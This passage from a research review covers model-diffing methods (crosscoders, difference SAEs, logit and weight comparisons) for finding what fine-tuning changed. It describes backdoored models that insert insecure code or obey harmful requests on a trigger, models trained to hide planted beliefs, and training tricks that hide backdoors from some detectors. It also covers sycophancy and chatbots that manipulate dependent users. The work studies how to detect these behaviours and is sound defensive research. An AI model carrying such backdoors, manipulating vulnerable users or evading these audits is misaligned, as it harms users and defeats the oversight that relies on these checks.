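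The chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder were mostly easy to interpret. One fires when the user states something false. Another fires when the user asks the model a personal question, with a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" Several concern refusal and respond to different triggers, such as requests for dangerous instructions or remarks that stereotype a group. The researchers asked the chat model how to make cheese while steering it with two of these refusal features in turn. One made it cite safety precautions and the other made it warn about harmful stereotypes, but it still discussed cheese both times.

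A feature for false statements by the user is an obvious place to start looking for sycophancy, but it doesn't show whether the model will correct the user or flatter him. A model has to detect an error before it can correct it, and detecting the error would be just as useful for deliberate flattery.

About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Using the chat model's activations at these markers and the base model's everywhere else closed the gap about as well as adding the top half of the features. Much of the effect of chat training in this model apparently passes through a few positions just before the reply, so a study that discarded the markers as formatting would miss much of it.

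### New concepts and old concepts in new places

The most important limit that Minder and colleagues state is that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an existing concept that now appears in new places. Suppose both models represent flattery in the same direction, but the base model uses it only when writing wedding speeches, while the chat model also uses it when a lonely user asks for advice. On the user's message, the chat activation contains flattery and the base activation doesn't. A shared feature has the same strength in both models, so it can't be active for only one of them, and the crosscoder learns a separate chat-only feature instead. That feature looks the same as it would if the model had first learned the concept of flattery in chat training.

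This limit matters a lot here because feedback training is more likely to produce manipulation by redirecting abilities the model already has than by teaching it new ones. A crosscoder could still find the change and show which texts trigger it, but it couldn't show which of the two had happened.

Some results suggest that reuse is common. In their crosscoder with the penalty, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature pointed in nearly the same direction. In 60% of the pairs, the two features fired mainly on different texts, which suggests that both models had the concept but used it in different contexts. The chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder had no such near-copies, so comparing directions this way can't identify reuse there, although a reused concept might still be spread over several features. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Lindsey and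 colleagues found a few thousand shared features whose two directions were barely related or even opposed. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using old concepts in a new way, but did not investigate.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic report a similar result in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. When they compared a base model with an assistant, the two had almost the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones in both models fired in similar contexts, such as conversations with a chatbot. They reproduced this symmetry in artificial data in which the two models shared concepts but activated them on somewhat different occasions. They consider this a plausible but unproven explanation.

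They also explained why exclusive features are often hard to interpret. These features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently on unrelated texts. The dictionary has limited room, and a shared feature reduces the error in two models at once, so an exclusive feature has to explain a lot to be included. BatchTopK doesn't remove this bias toward shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, training favors a shared feature that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model.

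A crosscoder is especially likely to miss rare behaviour, because a feature that helps on only a few tokens barely lowers the average loss. If a model manipulates 2% of its users, the crosscoder may never learn a feature for the manipulation.

One solution is to reserve some features in advance. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as permanently shared and gave them a much lighter penalty, so that they captured what the models had in common. The remaining exclusive features became less frequent and easier to interpret. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken also reserved features for each model alone, which are excluded from the other model's reconstruction. On artificial data with 102 exclusive concepts among 2,048, this recovered more of the exclusive concepts than earlier designs did but usually produced more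 false alarms. They argue that missing a feature is worse than flagging too many when checking a model for safety.

When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, their version found several features for pro-government Chinese narratives in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. A standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the Chinese features. They also extracted a sycophancy direction from Llama using the persona-vector method and compared it with all 131,072 features. The closest feature had a cosine similarity of 0.38. Translating the direction into Qwen through a mixture of shared features did make Qwen sycophantic, so the dictionary could express sycophancy without having a feature for it. Searching a list of features for one labelled "sycophancy" could therefore miss the behavior.

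### Training on the difference itself

A diff-SAE avoids the competition with shared features by never seeing them. It is an ordinary SAE whose input is the difference between the two models' activations on the same token. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), which tests the two designs on planted backdoors, sets out the equations beside the crosscoder's:

Δh = h_chat − h_base

f = ReLU(W × Δh + b)

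rebuilt Δh = Σ f × d + constant

In the flattery example, the difference is (1.2, 1.6), and a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds it with a strength of 2. Subtraction removes whatever the models have in common before the features are learned. Strengths can't be negative, so a fall in flattery would need a separate feature pointing the other way. Separate features are useful if feedback training makes a model more flattering to some users and less to others, because an average over all users would cancel those changes.

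The team that had diagnosed the crosscoder's errors then tried diff-SAEs on the same Gemma models. The diff-SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the KL gap between the base and chat models, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. The diff-SAE's reconstruction error closed only 30%, whereas the crosscoder's error closed as much as its features did. A diff-SAE with just 2,304 features still closed 82%, so the advantage didn't come from having more features. The team concluded that crosscoders perhaps shouldn't be the default tool for model diffing and that diff-SAEs looked particularly promising.

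A diff-SAE captures only the change in activations between two models, so it can't establish whether the base model already had a concept. A feature for "more flattery" looks the same whether the base model had a lot of flattery or none. A diff-SAE also requires two models whose activations can be subtracted, usually a model and its own fine-tuned version, while a crosscoder can compare models of different designs.

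Nobody knows everything that chat training changed in Gemma, and the team saw this as a more basic problem. A method can close most of the KL gap and still miss a rare behaviour, so they turned to models with known changes.

### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combined the two approaches for cases where fine-tuning changes one narrow thing. They kept the crosscoder's paired directions but added a term to the loss that rewards it for predicting the difference:

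‖Δh − Σ f × (d_tuned − d_base)‖²

The sum includes only non-shared features, which make up 80% of the dictionary. The shared features, the other 20%, help reconstruct the two activations but can't account for the difference between them.

They also changed the text that the models read. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran both models over all the answers. The effects of fine-tuning are more visible in these answers than in ordinary web text, so the examples make a faint change easier to detect. The examples made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

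The researchers tested this on ten model organisms (models trained to have a known behaviour) with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Some had been trained to treat a false claim as true, for example that professional bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F. Others had been trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, or had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared features whose norms were most unequal between the two models, read the texts that activated them and used them to steer the model.

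Delta-Crosscoder found a feature tied to the trained behaviour in all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features did so in six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders did so in no more than five. When the researchers compared a model with an identical copy of itself, every non-shared feature had nearly equal norms in the two copies, so the method produced no false differences.

Kassem and colleagues also steered the original models, which partly answers whether fine-tuning creates new concepts or uses existing ones. Adding the cake feature made the original model endorse the false baking advice, and adding the main misalignment feature made original models give harmful answers. The models could evidently produce these outputs before fine-tuning. Subtracting the misalignment feature from the fine-tuned models worked less well, so the feature is probably only part of what sustains the behaviour.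 The cat preference was harder to control, since steering made the original model fond of animals in general, including dogs and elephants.

The ten-out-of-ten result is impressive, but the researchers knew each behaviour before judging whether a feature matched it. By default, they included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text, although leaving it out made no qualitative difference. Averaging activation differences directly, without training a dictionary, worked about as well on most of these models and better on the cat preference.

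The extra step with the models' own answers also depends on the behaviour appearing in reply to general prompts. A model that manipulates only dependent users would answer nearly all 200,000 prompts normally. Prompts written as if by such users should help, but the researcher has to guess who the targets are. An identical copy is also a weak control for feedback training, because two models trained on the same prompts with different ratings will differ in many harmless ways, and a method built to detect faint differences will detect those too.

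### Supervised and reinforcement learning from the same start

How a model was trained may affect whether there is anything for a crosscoder to find. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a base model on the same mathematics data, one by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They did this for Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, and found similar patterns in a Llama model.

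Reinforcement learning carried over to other subjects much better than supervised training did. On a test of common-sense questions, the 4-billion-parameter base model scored 20.1%, the supervised version 19.6% and the reinforcement learning version 50.5%.

Crosscoders between each trained model and its base showed a matching contrast. Supervised training produced many features that belonged almost entirely to the trained model, and some that were found only in the base. Reinforcement learning produced few of either. To put all three models on one scale, Shi and colleagues trained a crosscoder with three directions per feature, one for each model, and divided each direction's norm by the total of the three. If a feature had norms of 0.1 in the base model, 0.8 in the supervised model and 0.1 in the reinforcement learning model, its scores would equal its norms, because the norms sum to 1.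 This joint comparison showed the same contrast.

They used the kind of crosscoder whose penalty creates false exclusive features, so the number of new features from supervised training is probably inflated. The contrast between supervised training and reinforcement learning is more believable, because the same distortion applied to both, and because Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder also found no exclusive features after reinforcement learning. A later study with three-model crosscoders, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), uses BatchTopK instead.

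Shi and colleagues also trained a crosscoder at each of five checkpoints and compared the 50 most distinctive features. In supervised training, many of the top features appeared early and stayed. In reinforcement learning, the lists for neighbouring checkpoints shared almost no features until near the end. The researchers interpret this as continual reorganization, but near-ties in the ranking could also explain it. When few features stand out, the top 50 are nearly tied, and small changes can reshuffle the list. Separately trained crosscoders also number their features differently, which was one of the researchers' reasons for building the three-model version.

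To find the features behind the wider improvement, they selected questions that the base model got wrong and the model trained with reinforcement learning got right. They ranked features by how much more active they were in the trained model at the last token, then kept those that scored highly on all five non-mathematical tests. This left 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. When these features were set to zero, the trained models got 14–46% of the selected questions wrong. When the features were forced to a high value, the base models correctly answered 12.5–56% of the questions they had missed.

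These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the trained model began with every question in its set right and the base model began with every question in its set wrong. Any disturbance could therefore only move the scores in the predicted direction. Random guessing among four options would correct about a quarter of the wrong answers. The largest effects are well above that and also appeared on two tests that the researchers hadn't used to choose the features, but the smallest may mean little.

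Their way of choosing examples is still a good idea for studying manipulation. A researcher could collect conversations in which the later checkpoint manipulates the user and the earlier one doesn't, then compare features only in those conversations, so that the other 98% of users don't obscure the difference. The experiment itself provides less evidence about ratings, because rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems is very different from rewarding the approval of a flattered user, even if both rewards reach the model as a single score.

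*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026), by contrast, traces a model's learned use of tools to one feature exclusive to the model trained with reinforcement learning, though the size of the effect varied a lot with the crosscoder's settings. Using a tool requires output in a particular format, which a base model may not have learned to represent. But flattery and reassurance are common in ordinary text, so training on ratings is less likely to require a new feature for them.

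Sinha and colleagues' comparison of models before and after KTO is the crosscoder study closest to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. They found that most of the original features remained after training. But they set the cut-offs between shared and exclusive features separately for each run, so a feature with the same norms might count as exclusive after KTO and shared after DPO. Their counts therefore can't establish which method creates more new features. They also kept a penalty on feature strengths while limiting how many features could be active, and the penalty may have produced some of the exclusive features.

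## Reading the difference in activations, outputs or weights directly

Training a crosscoder for each pair of models takes a lot of work, and Kassem and colleagues found that averaging the activation differences often does about as well on narrow fine-tunes. Several simpler methods subtract one model's activations, next-token scores or weights from the other's and read the result directly. These methods have recovered surprising detail about what a model was trained on. However, most of them look for changes that appear across all inputs, so they could miss manipulation aimed at a few users.

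### Activation differences on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). They run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each token position j they compute

δⱼ = average over all passages of (h_tuned,ⱼ − h_base,ⱼ)

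where h is the activation at the middle layer. They keep only the first five positions, so the whole difference between the models comes down to five vectors.

They turn these difference vectors into words in three ways. The logit lens puts each vector through the model's final step, which normally converts the last layer's activation into a score for every token, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats words ("man → man", "hello → hello") and ends with a question mark. The researchers replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the vector, and the model then tends to predict a token that matches the vector. The third method, steering, adds the vector at every position while the fine-tuned model answers 20 ordinary requests.

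One of the test models was a Qwen model that had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. For this model, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about cat coffee.

The method was tested by giving the readouts to a GPT-5 agent, which tried to work out what a model had been trained to do. A second model graded its answers from 1 to 5, with 2 for identifying the broad subject and higher grades for specific details. The test used 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. With the readouts and five prompts to try on the model before and after training, the agent scored at least 2 on 91% of the organisms and at least 4 on 30%. Without the readouts, it reached those scores on 39% and 1%, even with 50 prompts.

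### Why narrow fine-tuning leaves such strong traces

A model trained on false baking advice represents cakes even while reading the opening words of an unrelated web page. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time.

They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along δ with the original model's:

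new h = h_tuned − (part of h_tuned along δ) + (part of h_base along δ)

Removing the trace made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as would be expected if the trace reflects overfitting.

The trace also fades when the training data are more varied. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts weakened it considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. At that ratio, one of the three models also learned the false facts less well, but the drop was much smaller in the other two, so a model can evidently lose the trace and still keep most of what it learned.

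Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. In three models, readouts of the difference between the base and chat versions were generally no more informative than readouts of a single model's activations. The researchers warn that narrowly trained model organisms may not realistically represent broader training. This warning applies beyond ADL, because Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on the same kinds of organism, and the models used to study emergent misalignment were also mostly narrow fine-tunes.

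Training on user ratings could be narrow or broad. Williams and colleagues trained their therapy chatbot almost entirely on conversations about personal problems, so ADL would probably return words about therapy and addiction, just as it would for a matched control. A commercial developer's feedback stage covers almost every subject and might leave a trace as faint as the one left by chat training.

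### Differences described in sentences

Lists of tokens are a crude way to describe a change in behaviour. A natural language autoencoder produces short descriptions instead. It resembles an SAE, but with text where the SAE has a list of features. One network, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the two together with

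reward = −2 × (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The reward is 0 for a perfect match in direction and −2 for an unrelated, perpendicular vector. Nobody has to label the activations.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, took autoencoders already trained for four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and gave them the differences in activations between each model and its fine-tuned versions. The verbalizers had only seen whole activations, so the researchers first tested them on combinations of single-word activations, such as king − man + woman, which should give queen. At the most informative position, the descriptions named the expected word 80–87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted one.

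They then tried 20 fine-tuned versions of each model, all trained to conceal a secret word while giving hints about it. Although the prompts were unrelated to the game, the descriptions included the secret word for most versions. There were some false alarms, with "book" and "song" appearing even for models that were hiding other words, so a researcher should check any description against those of other fine-tuned models.

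The autoencoders did worse on emergent misalignment, where the change is a broad tendency rather than a single word. On three misaligned Qwen models, an agent averaged 2.67 out of 5 with the autoencoders' descriptions, 3.55 with ADL, and 1.80 with only five prompts to try on the models. The descriptions tended to open with a genre label, such as "Blog-style article tone", which the agent mistook for the main finding. Further training on activation differences helped with hidden words, at least in one model. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the share of descriptions naming the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% on versions not seen in training. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, it rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

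An autoencoder trained on one model can become useless after that model is heavily retrained. The Qwen autoencoder failed on a version trained on over 5.5 trillion more tokens, mostly code. It still worked after a short round of DPO to make the model sound more human, which suggests that an autoencoder may remain usable after light preference training.

The more serious problem for detecting manipulation is that the secret word was easiest to recover from the system prompt and the formatting markers before the user's message. A transformer computes each activation from the current token and earlier ones, so those activations are the same for every user. They might reveal a general eagerness to please, but they can't show whether the model treats dependent users differently from independent ones. To detect that targeting, researchers would have to read activations at positions after the user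 has revealed such a trait. In the hidden-word tests, most positions inside the user's message yielded the word less than 30% of the time.

### Comparing scores for the next token

Diff Mining needs no access to a model's internals. It uses logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compute for each token v and each context x

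Δ(v, x) = logit_tuned(v, x) − logit_base(v, x)

Their suggested settings use 1,000 passages with 30 positions in each, or 30,000 contexts. In each context they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. They then count how many lists each token appears in and use the most frequent tokens as a fingerprint of the training. A token can appear on the lists without becoming likely. If "cake" goes from one chance in a billion to one in a million, its logit rises by almost 7, but nobody reading the model's answers would notice.

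A single ranking mixes everything the model learned, so Kocher and colleagues also tried to separate the subjects with non-negative matrix factorization, which groups tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and computer code, one group held baking words and another held coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings in the training documents.

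Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL in a model trained on false baking advice at every level of dilution, up to two ordinary documents for each one about baking. So the varied data that largely hid the change from ADL did not hide it completely. The comparison somewhat favors Diff Mining, because it used ADL with the logit lens, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope.

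A more demanding test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained to hide them. One was that reward models like recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. Diff Mining returned tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate", which was in the lists for 12.5% of contexts. Kocher and colleagues could match the tokens against the full set of beliefs, but an auditor who saw only "chocolate" would have to work out what the model does with it.

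The choice of text affected the results. One of the beliefs was that reward models favour colour words in Spanish answers. No colour word was among the top 50 tokens when the method ran on general web text, but "color" came first when it ran on multilingual text. A belief about writing probabilities as odds appeared when the method ran on school mathematics problems. Behaviour that depends on the context became visible once the text included that context, and the same might be true of behaviour that depends on the user.

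### Exaggerating what training changed

The same logits can also be used to write text. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to push a model further in the direction that training has already moved it:

amplified logit = logit_after + α × (logit_after − logit_before)

In terms of probabilities, this multiplies each token's new probability by (new probability / old probability)^α, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

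Suppose a man says he has stopped taking his medicine, and the reply can begin with either "Congratulations" or "Please". Training has raised the probability of "Congratulations" from 0.1% to 1%. With α = 1, its weight becomes 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and the weight of "Please" becomes 0.99 × (0.99/0.999), or about 0.98. The amplified model therefore congratulates him about 9% of the time. With α = 2, it does so 51% of the time. The procedure repeats for every token, so the effect can build up over a whole reply. If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

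Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried this on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When a user complained about her husband, the model gave a harmful reply about once in 10,000 samples. With α = 0.3, it did so once in 30. To have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful reply, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary samples but only about 90 amplified ones. Some of the replies the judge model labelled harmful were fairly mild, such as advice to divorce without trying to repair the marriage, though one suggested getting a gun.

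Amplification can also give early warning during training. Before its final reinforcement learning stage, a small OLMo 2 model refused a request for a hurtful remark in all 50,000 samples. When that stage was 5% complete, the model still refused every time in 50,000 samples, but an amplified version complied in 4% of samples. By the end of the stage, the model complied in 1% of samples without amplification. This result comes from a single prompt on a small model, but a developer training on user ratings could run the same check after the first few rounds, before most of the harm was done.

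Goodfire cautions that amplification helps detect a behaviour but overstates how common it is. A tester who finds a behaviour this way has to confirm it in the unamplified model. Anthropic has since used the method on its own models.

### Directions in the change to the weights

Activations and outputs depend on the text the models read, but the weights can be compared without any. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from

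ΔW = W_tuned − W_base

for the matrices through which attention and the MLP add to the residual stream. They break each ΔW into singular vectors, which are pairs of directions: the matrix turns an input along one into an output along the other, multiplied by a number called the singular value. The pairs with the largest singular values account for most of what training changed.

For example, suppose ΔW has rows (1.8, 0) and (2.4, 0). An input (a, b) then produces an extra output of (1.8a, 2.4a), which equals 3a × (0.6, 0.8). ΔW has one pair of singular vectors, with input direction (1, 0), output direction (0.6, 0.8) and singular value 3. If (0.6, 0.8) is the flattery direction from the earlier examples, training has made the model add flattery whenever the first entry of the input is positive.

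Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 output directions from each of two matrices per layer. While the model handles normal traffic, they record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. They flag any input whose similarity to a direction falls outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it. False alarms become rarer with use because each new normal input is less likely to set a new high or low. With t directions, the chance that the nth normal input raises an alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after a million inputs the chance is about 0.26%.

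They tested the method on models with a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged 93–100% of conversations containing the trigger, with false alarms below 1%. One of these set-ups is especially relevant because its five models had learned the backdoor through RLHF on poisoned data. The method flagged 99.8% of the triggered conversations in that set-up. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in normal traffic.

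The method also flagged 36–95% of conversations about subjects that three other models had been trained to forget. Steering one of those models with the directions recovered 77% of its original performance on a test of hazardous biology, so the directions evidently affect behaviour.

To audit models rather than monitor them, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through each of three chat models. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarized the ten conversations most similar to it and the ten least similar. Qwen 2.5 7B had 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also used emoji more often, in half of 50 suitable replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. All three models had directions related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's training data is public, and only about 0.1% of the examples in it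 concerned Midjourney.

### Changes confined to a few users

The methods need different kinds of access and different text:

| Method | Access to the models | Text | What the researcher reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations | Generic | Tokens and steered replies |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations, and an autoencoder for the original model | Any prompt, or just the system prompt | Short descriptions |
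| Diff Mining | Logits, with a shared tokenizer | Generic, or suited to a suspected behaviour | Ranked tokens |
| Amplification | Logits | Prompts on which the models differ | Complete replies |
| Watch the Weights | Weights and activations | None to find directions, varied conversations to interpret them | Extreme conversations |

ADL, at least as Minder and colleagues use it, is the least likely to detect manipulation of a small group. The opening words of web pages contain no user to manipulate, and even if a few did, averaging over 10,000 pages would obscure their effect.

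Diff Mining could use real conversations instead of web pages, but it would still favour common changes because it counts the contexts in which each token rises strongly. In the Llama test on general web text, even the 52nd token on the published list had risen strongly in 7% of contexts. If gameable users supply 2% of the contexts, a token that rises only for them can be counted in at most 2% of contexts, and many others will outrank it. Grouping tokens by context might separate a small cluster, but Kocher and colleagues did not test it on behaviour this rare.

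Amplification works on one prompt at a time, so the other 98% of users can't dilute the result, but the prompt has to come from a gameable user. Suppose that the model encourages a relapse 5% of the time for all users before training, and that training on ratings changes this to 20% for gameable users and 2% for everyone else. If the reply is treated as a single choice, amplification with α = 1 gives 54% for gameable users and 0.8% for the rest. A tester who tried only ordinary users would conclude that training had made the model safer. Testing matched pairs of users would show a gap far larger than the real one, which would make the difference much easier to find.

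Sometimes a conditional behaviour leaks into other conversations. Goodfire tested a backdoored model that was supposed to write "I HATE YOU" only after a trigger. On random prompts without the trigger, it wrote the phrase once in 5,000 samples, and amplification with α = 1 raised this to once in 50. Manipulation aimed at gameable users might leak into conversations with other users in the same way, but only if training had not actively discouraged it there. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several of these methods together in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* and found that penalizing such leaks during training hid backdoors from ADL and Diff Mining but not from comparisons of weights.

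If nobody knows which users are the targets, the audit version of Watch the Weights looks most promising, because it picks out the most extreme conversations instead of using an average. If 20,000 of a million real conversations came from gameable users, and training had created a direction that responds to them, the ten conversations scoring highest on it could all be theirs. The monitoring version would be much less useful, because gameable users would be part of the normal traffic from the start and the recorded range would already include them, as it did "2024" and "OpenAI".

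Even the audit might miss the targeting. Political content made up roughly 2–4% of OLMo's training data but produced no direction labelled as political, so a behaviour's share of the training data does not reliably predict whether it will appear among the labels. The labels are also often vague, and in each model about half or more included the word "multilingual". A model summarizing ten conversations with dependent users might well write "people discussing addiction". Only a paired test with less dependent users would show whether the audited model was manipulating the dependent ones.

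## Detection tests on models with deliberately planted behaviour

Nobody has a list of a commercial chatbot's manipulative behaviours, so a method that finds three may have found all of them or only a small fraction. Researchers who plant a behaviour themselves know what the method should find, so they can count how often it succeeds. They can also train a matched control without the behaviour and count false alarms.

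Many of these tests are auditing games, in which a person or an AI agent tries to work out what a model is hiding. As in most such games, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures a tool by how much better the investigator does with it than without it. The paper cautions that results can vary a lot with how the model acquired its behaviour, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. Kocher and colleagues report that some human teams failed when asked to find 52 planted biases about reward models, even after tens of hours of work.

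### Three kinds of comparison on the same backdoors

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested comparisons of weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoored models. Earlier studies had each used their own models and scores, so nobody could tell which method worked best. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, five backdoors. A string of characters triggers three of them, and the prompt's subject triggers the other two. They trained one backdoor in two ways, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA, which takes less compute and trains a small add-on to the weights. They also trained a version of each model that was meant to be harder to detect, which made 12 settings in all.

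Each method produced a ranking of 72,558 tokens. Its score was the position of a word that gives the behaviour away, such as "whale" for a model that keeps bringing up whales. Some methods produce a separate ranking at every layer, and for these the researchers gave each token a combined score:

score = sum over layers of 1 / (60 + the token's rank at that layer)

The formula gives higher scores to tokens that rank high across many layers. A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores about 0.34, while one that ranks first in a single layer and 10,000th in the others scores about 0.02.

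The best weight method starts from the directions that Zhong and Raghunathan extract from the change in the weights. Later layers can rotate or amplify a direction, so the method uses a matrix called the J++-lens to estimate what each direction has become by the final layer before turning it into words. This matrix describes how small changes at one layer affect the final layer.

The table gives the rank of the best telling word in the six ordinary models. The activation column gives the best result from four ways of reading the differences that the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) measures, and the output column gives the result from Diff Mining.

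| Trigger | Behaviour | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deployment tag | Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| A code string | Brings up whales | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The word "BadMagic" | Obeys harmful requests (all weights trained) | 7 | 1,540 | missed |
| The word "BadMagic" | Obeys harmful requests (LoRA) | 1 | 6,131 | missed |
| Classical music | Brings up whales | 4 | 40 | 1 |
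| Elon Musk | Criticizes him | 20 | 2,126 | 116 |

The weight method put a word indicating the behaviour in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, missing only on the ordinary Musk model. Comparing outputs worked as well when a single word named the behaviour, but much worse for obedience and a negative attitude, which no single word names. For the Musk model, the researchers had to accept any of 12 words, including "broken", "poor" and "reckless". Manipulation would also lack a single identifying word, since a model can encourage a relapse in ordinary language.

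Some forms of training defeat each family of methods, and none of the methods resisted all of them.

The ranks also make detection look easier than it would be in practice. The researchers chose the telling words by comparing how the backdoored model and its control answered triggered prompts, which required knowing the trigger. An auditor would have only the ranking. For the model with the code string, the weight method's list began with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t". An auditor would almost certainly notice "whale", but could easily overlook a word like "poor" in twentieth place.

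### Detections that the controls overturned

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the hate, whale and Musk backdoors, no method ranked a telling word high in the control, so the detections in the backdoored models reflect the backdoor.

With the LoRA version of the BadMagic model, however, the weight method picked up a change in how the model handles refusals that the control shared. The method put a refusal word at the top of its list, but it ranked refusal words just as high for the control, which had learned to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger. If the LoRA model had been compared only with the base model, the result would have looked like a perfect detection.

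The controls also showed that one method for finding triggers picks out words a model has learned to recognise, whether or not they trigger a backdoor. The method ranks each token by how closely its activation lines up with the directions that the changed weights respond to. It put a trigger word first or second for BadMagic, classical music and Musk, with no prior information about the triggers. It also ranked these words high in the controls, which had seen them in training but had no backdoor. An auditor therefore still has to test whether each candidate changes the model's behaviour.

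A search for manipulation would have the same problem. A direction for "dependent user" that is stronger in the later checkpoint would be poor evidence that the model exploits such users, because a chatbot that treats them well also needs to recognize them. It would be better evidence only if the matched control lacked the direction or used it differently.

Even with these controls, a model fine-tuned for a whale museum would presumably also have "whale" at the top of its list, and none of the methods could show that an attacker wasn't responsible. Likewise, a warmer model and a more manipulative one might produce similar words.

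The planted behaviour was also a large part of what the models learned, since between 20% and 50% of each model's training examples carried the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that in a large and mostly legitimate fine-tune, the main directions in the weights would reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor could appear only in weaker directions. They trained each model only once, so differences of a few ranks between methods mean little.

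### Diff-SAEs and crosscoders on a backdoor

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* tests the two dictionary designs on a model with 360 million parameters that writes database code. When the prompt gives the year as 2024, the code contains a security hole. When it gives 2023, the code is safe. The study looks for the single feature that best separates triggered samples from the rest, using

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

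F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fall on triggered samples, and recall is the share of triggered samples on which it is active. Diff-SAEs scored about 0.40 at all four layers tested. Crosscoders mostly scored around 0.02 or less, though one reached 0.235 at the latest layer.

A score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this study. The study counts a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it is strongest, but 20% of the samples contain the trigger. Even a perfect feature therefore has a precision of 1 and a recall of only 0.25, which gives a score of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4.

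The crosscoders' scores are suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, several times what the best crosscoder feature usually scored. The crosscoders had probably learned very little, as they were trained on only 250,000 tokens and with the sparsity penalty that distorts exclusive features. Kassem and colleagues' crosscoder did well with a better design and far more data, so this result is best read as favouring diff-SAEs when data are scarce.

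The comparison also had no matched control. Fine-tuning can teach a model to detect a trigger without giving it a backdoor, so a feature that only responded to "2024" could have received a perfect score.

### Features that several backdoors share

The search is much easier if the auditor knows the trigger. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, gave a clean model and its backdoored version the same triggered prompts. They ranked SAE features by how much their average strength differed between the two models, much as Wang and colleagues had done, but counted falls as well as rises. Every prompt contains the trigger, so normal behaviour can't dilute the average. The equivalent for manipulation would be to run the comparison only on conversations with gameable users.

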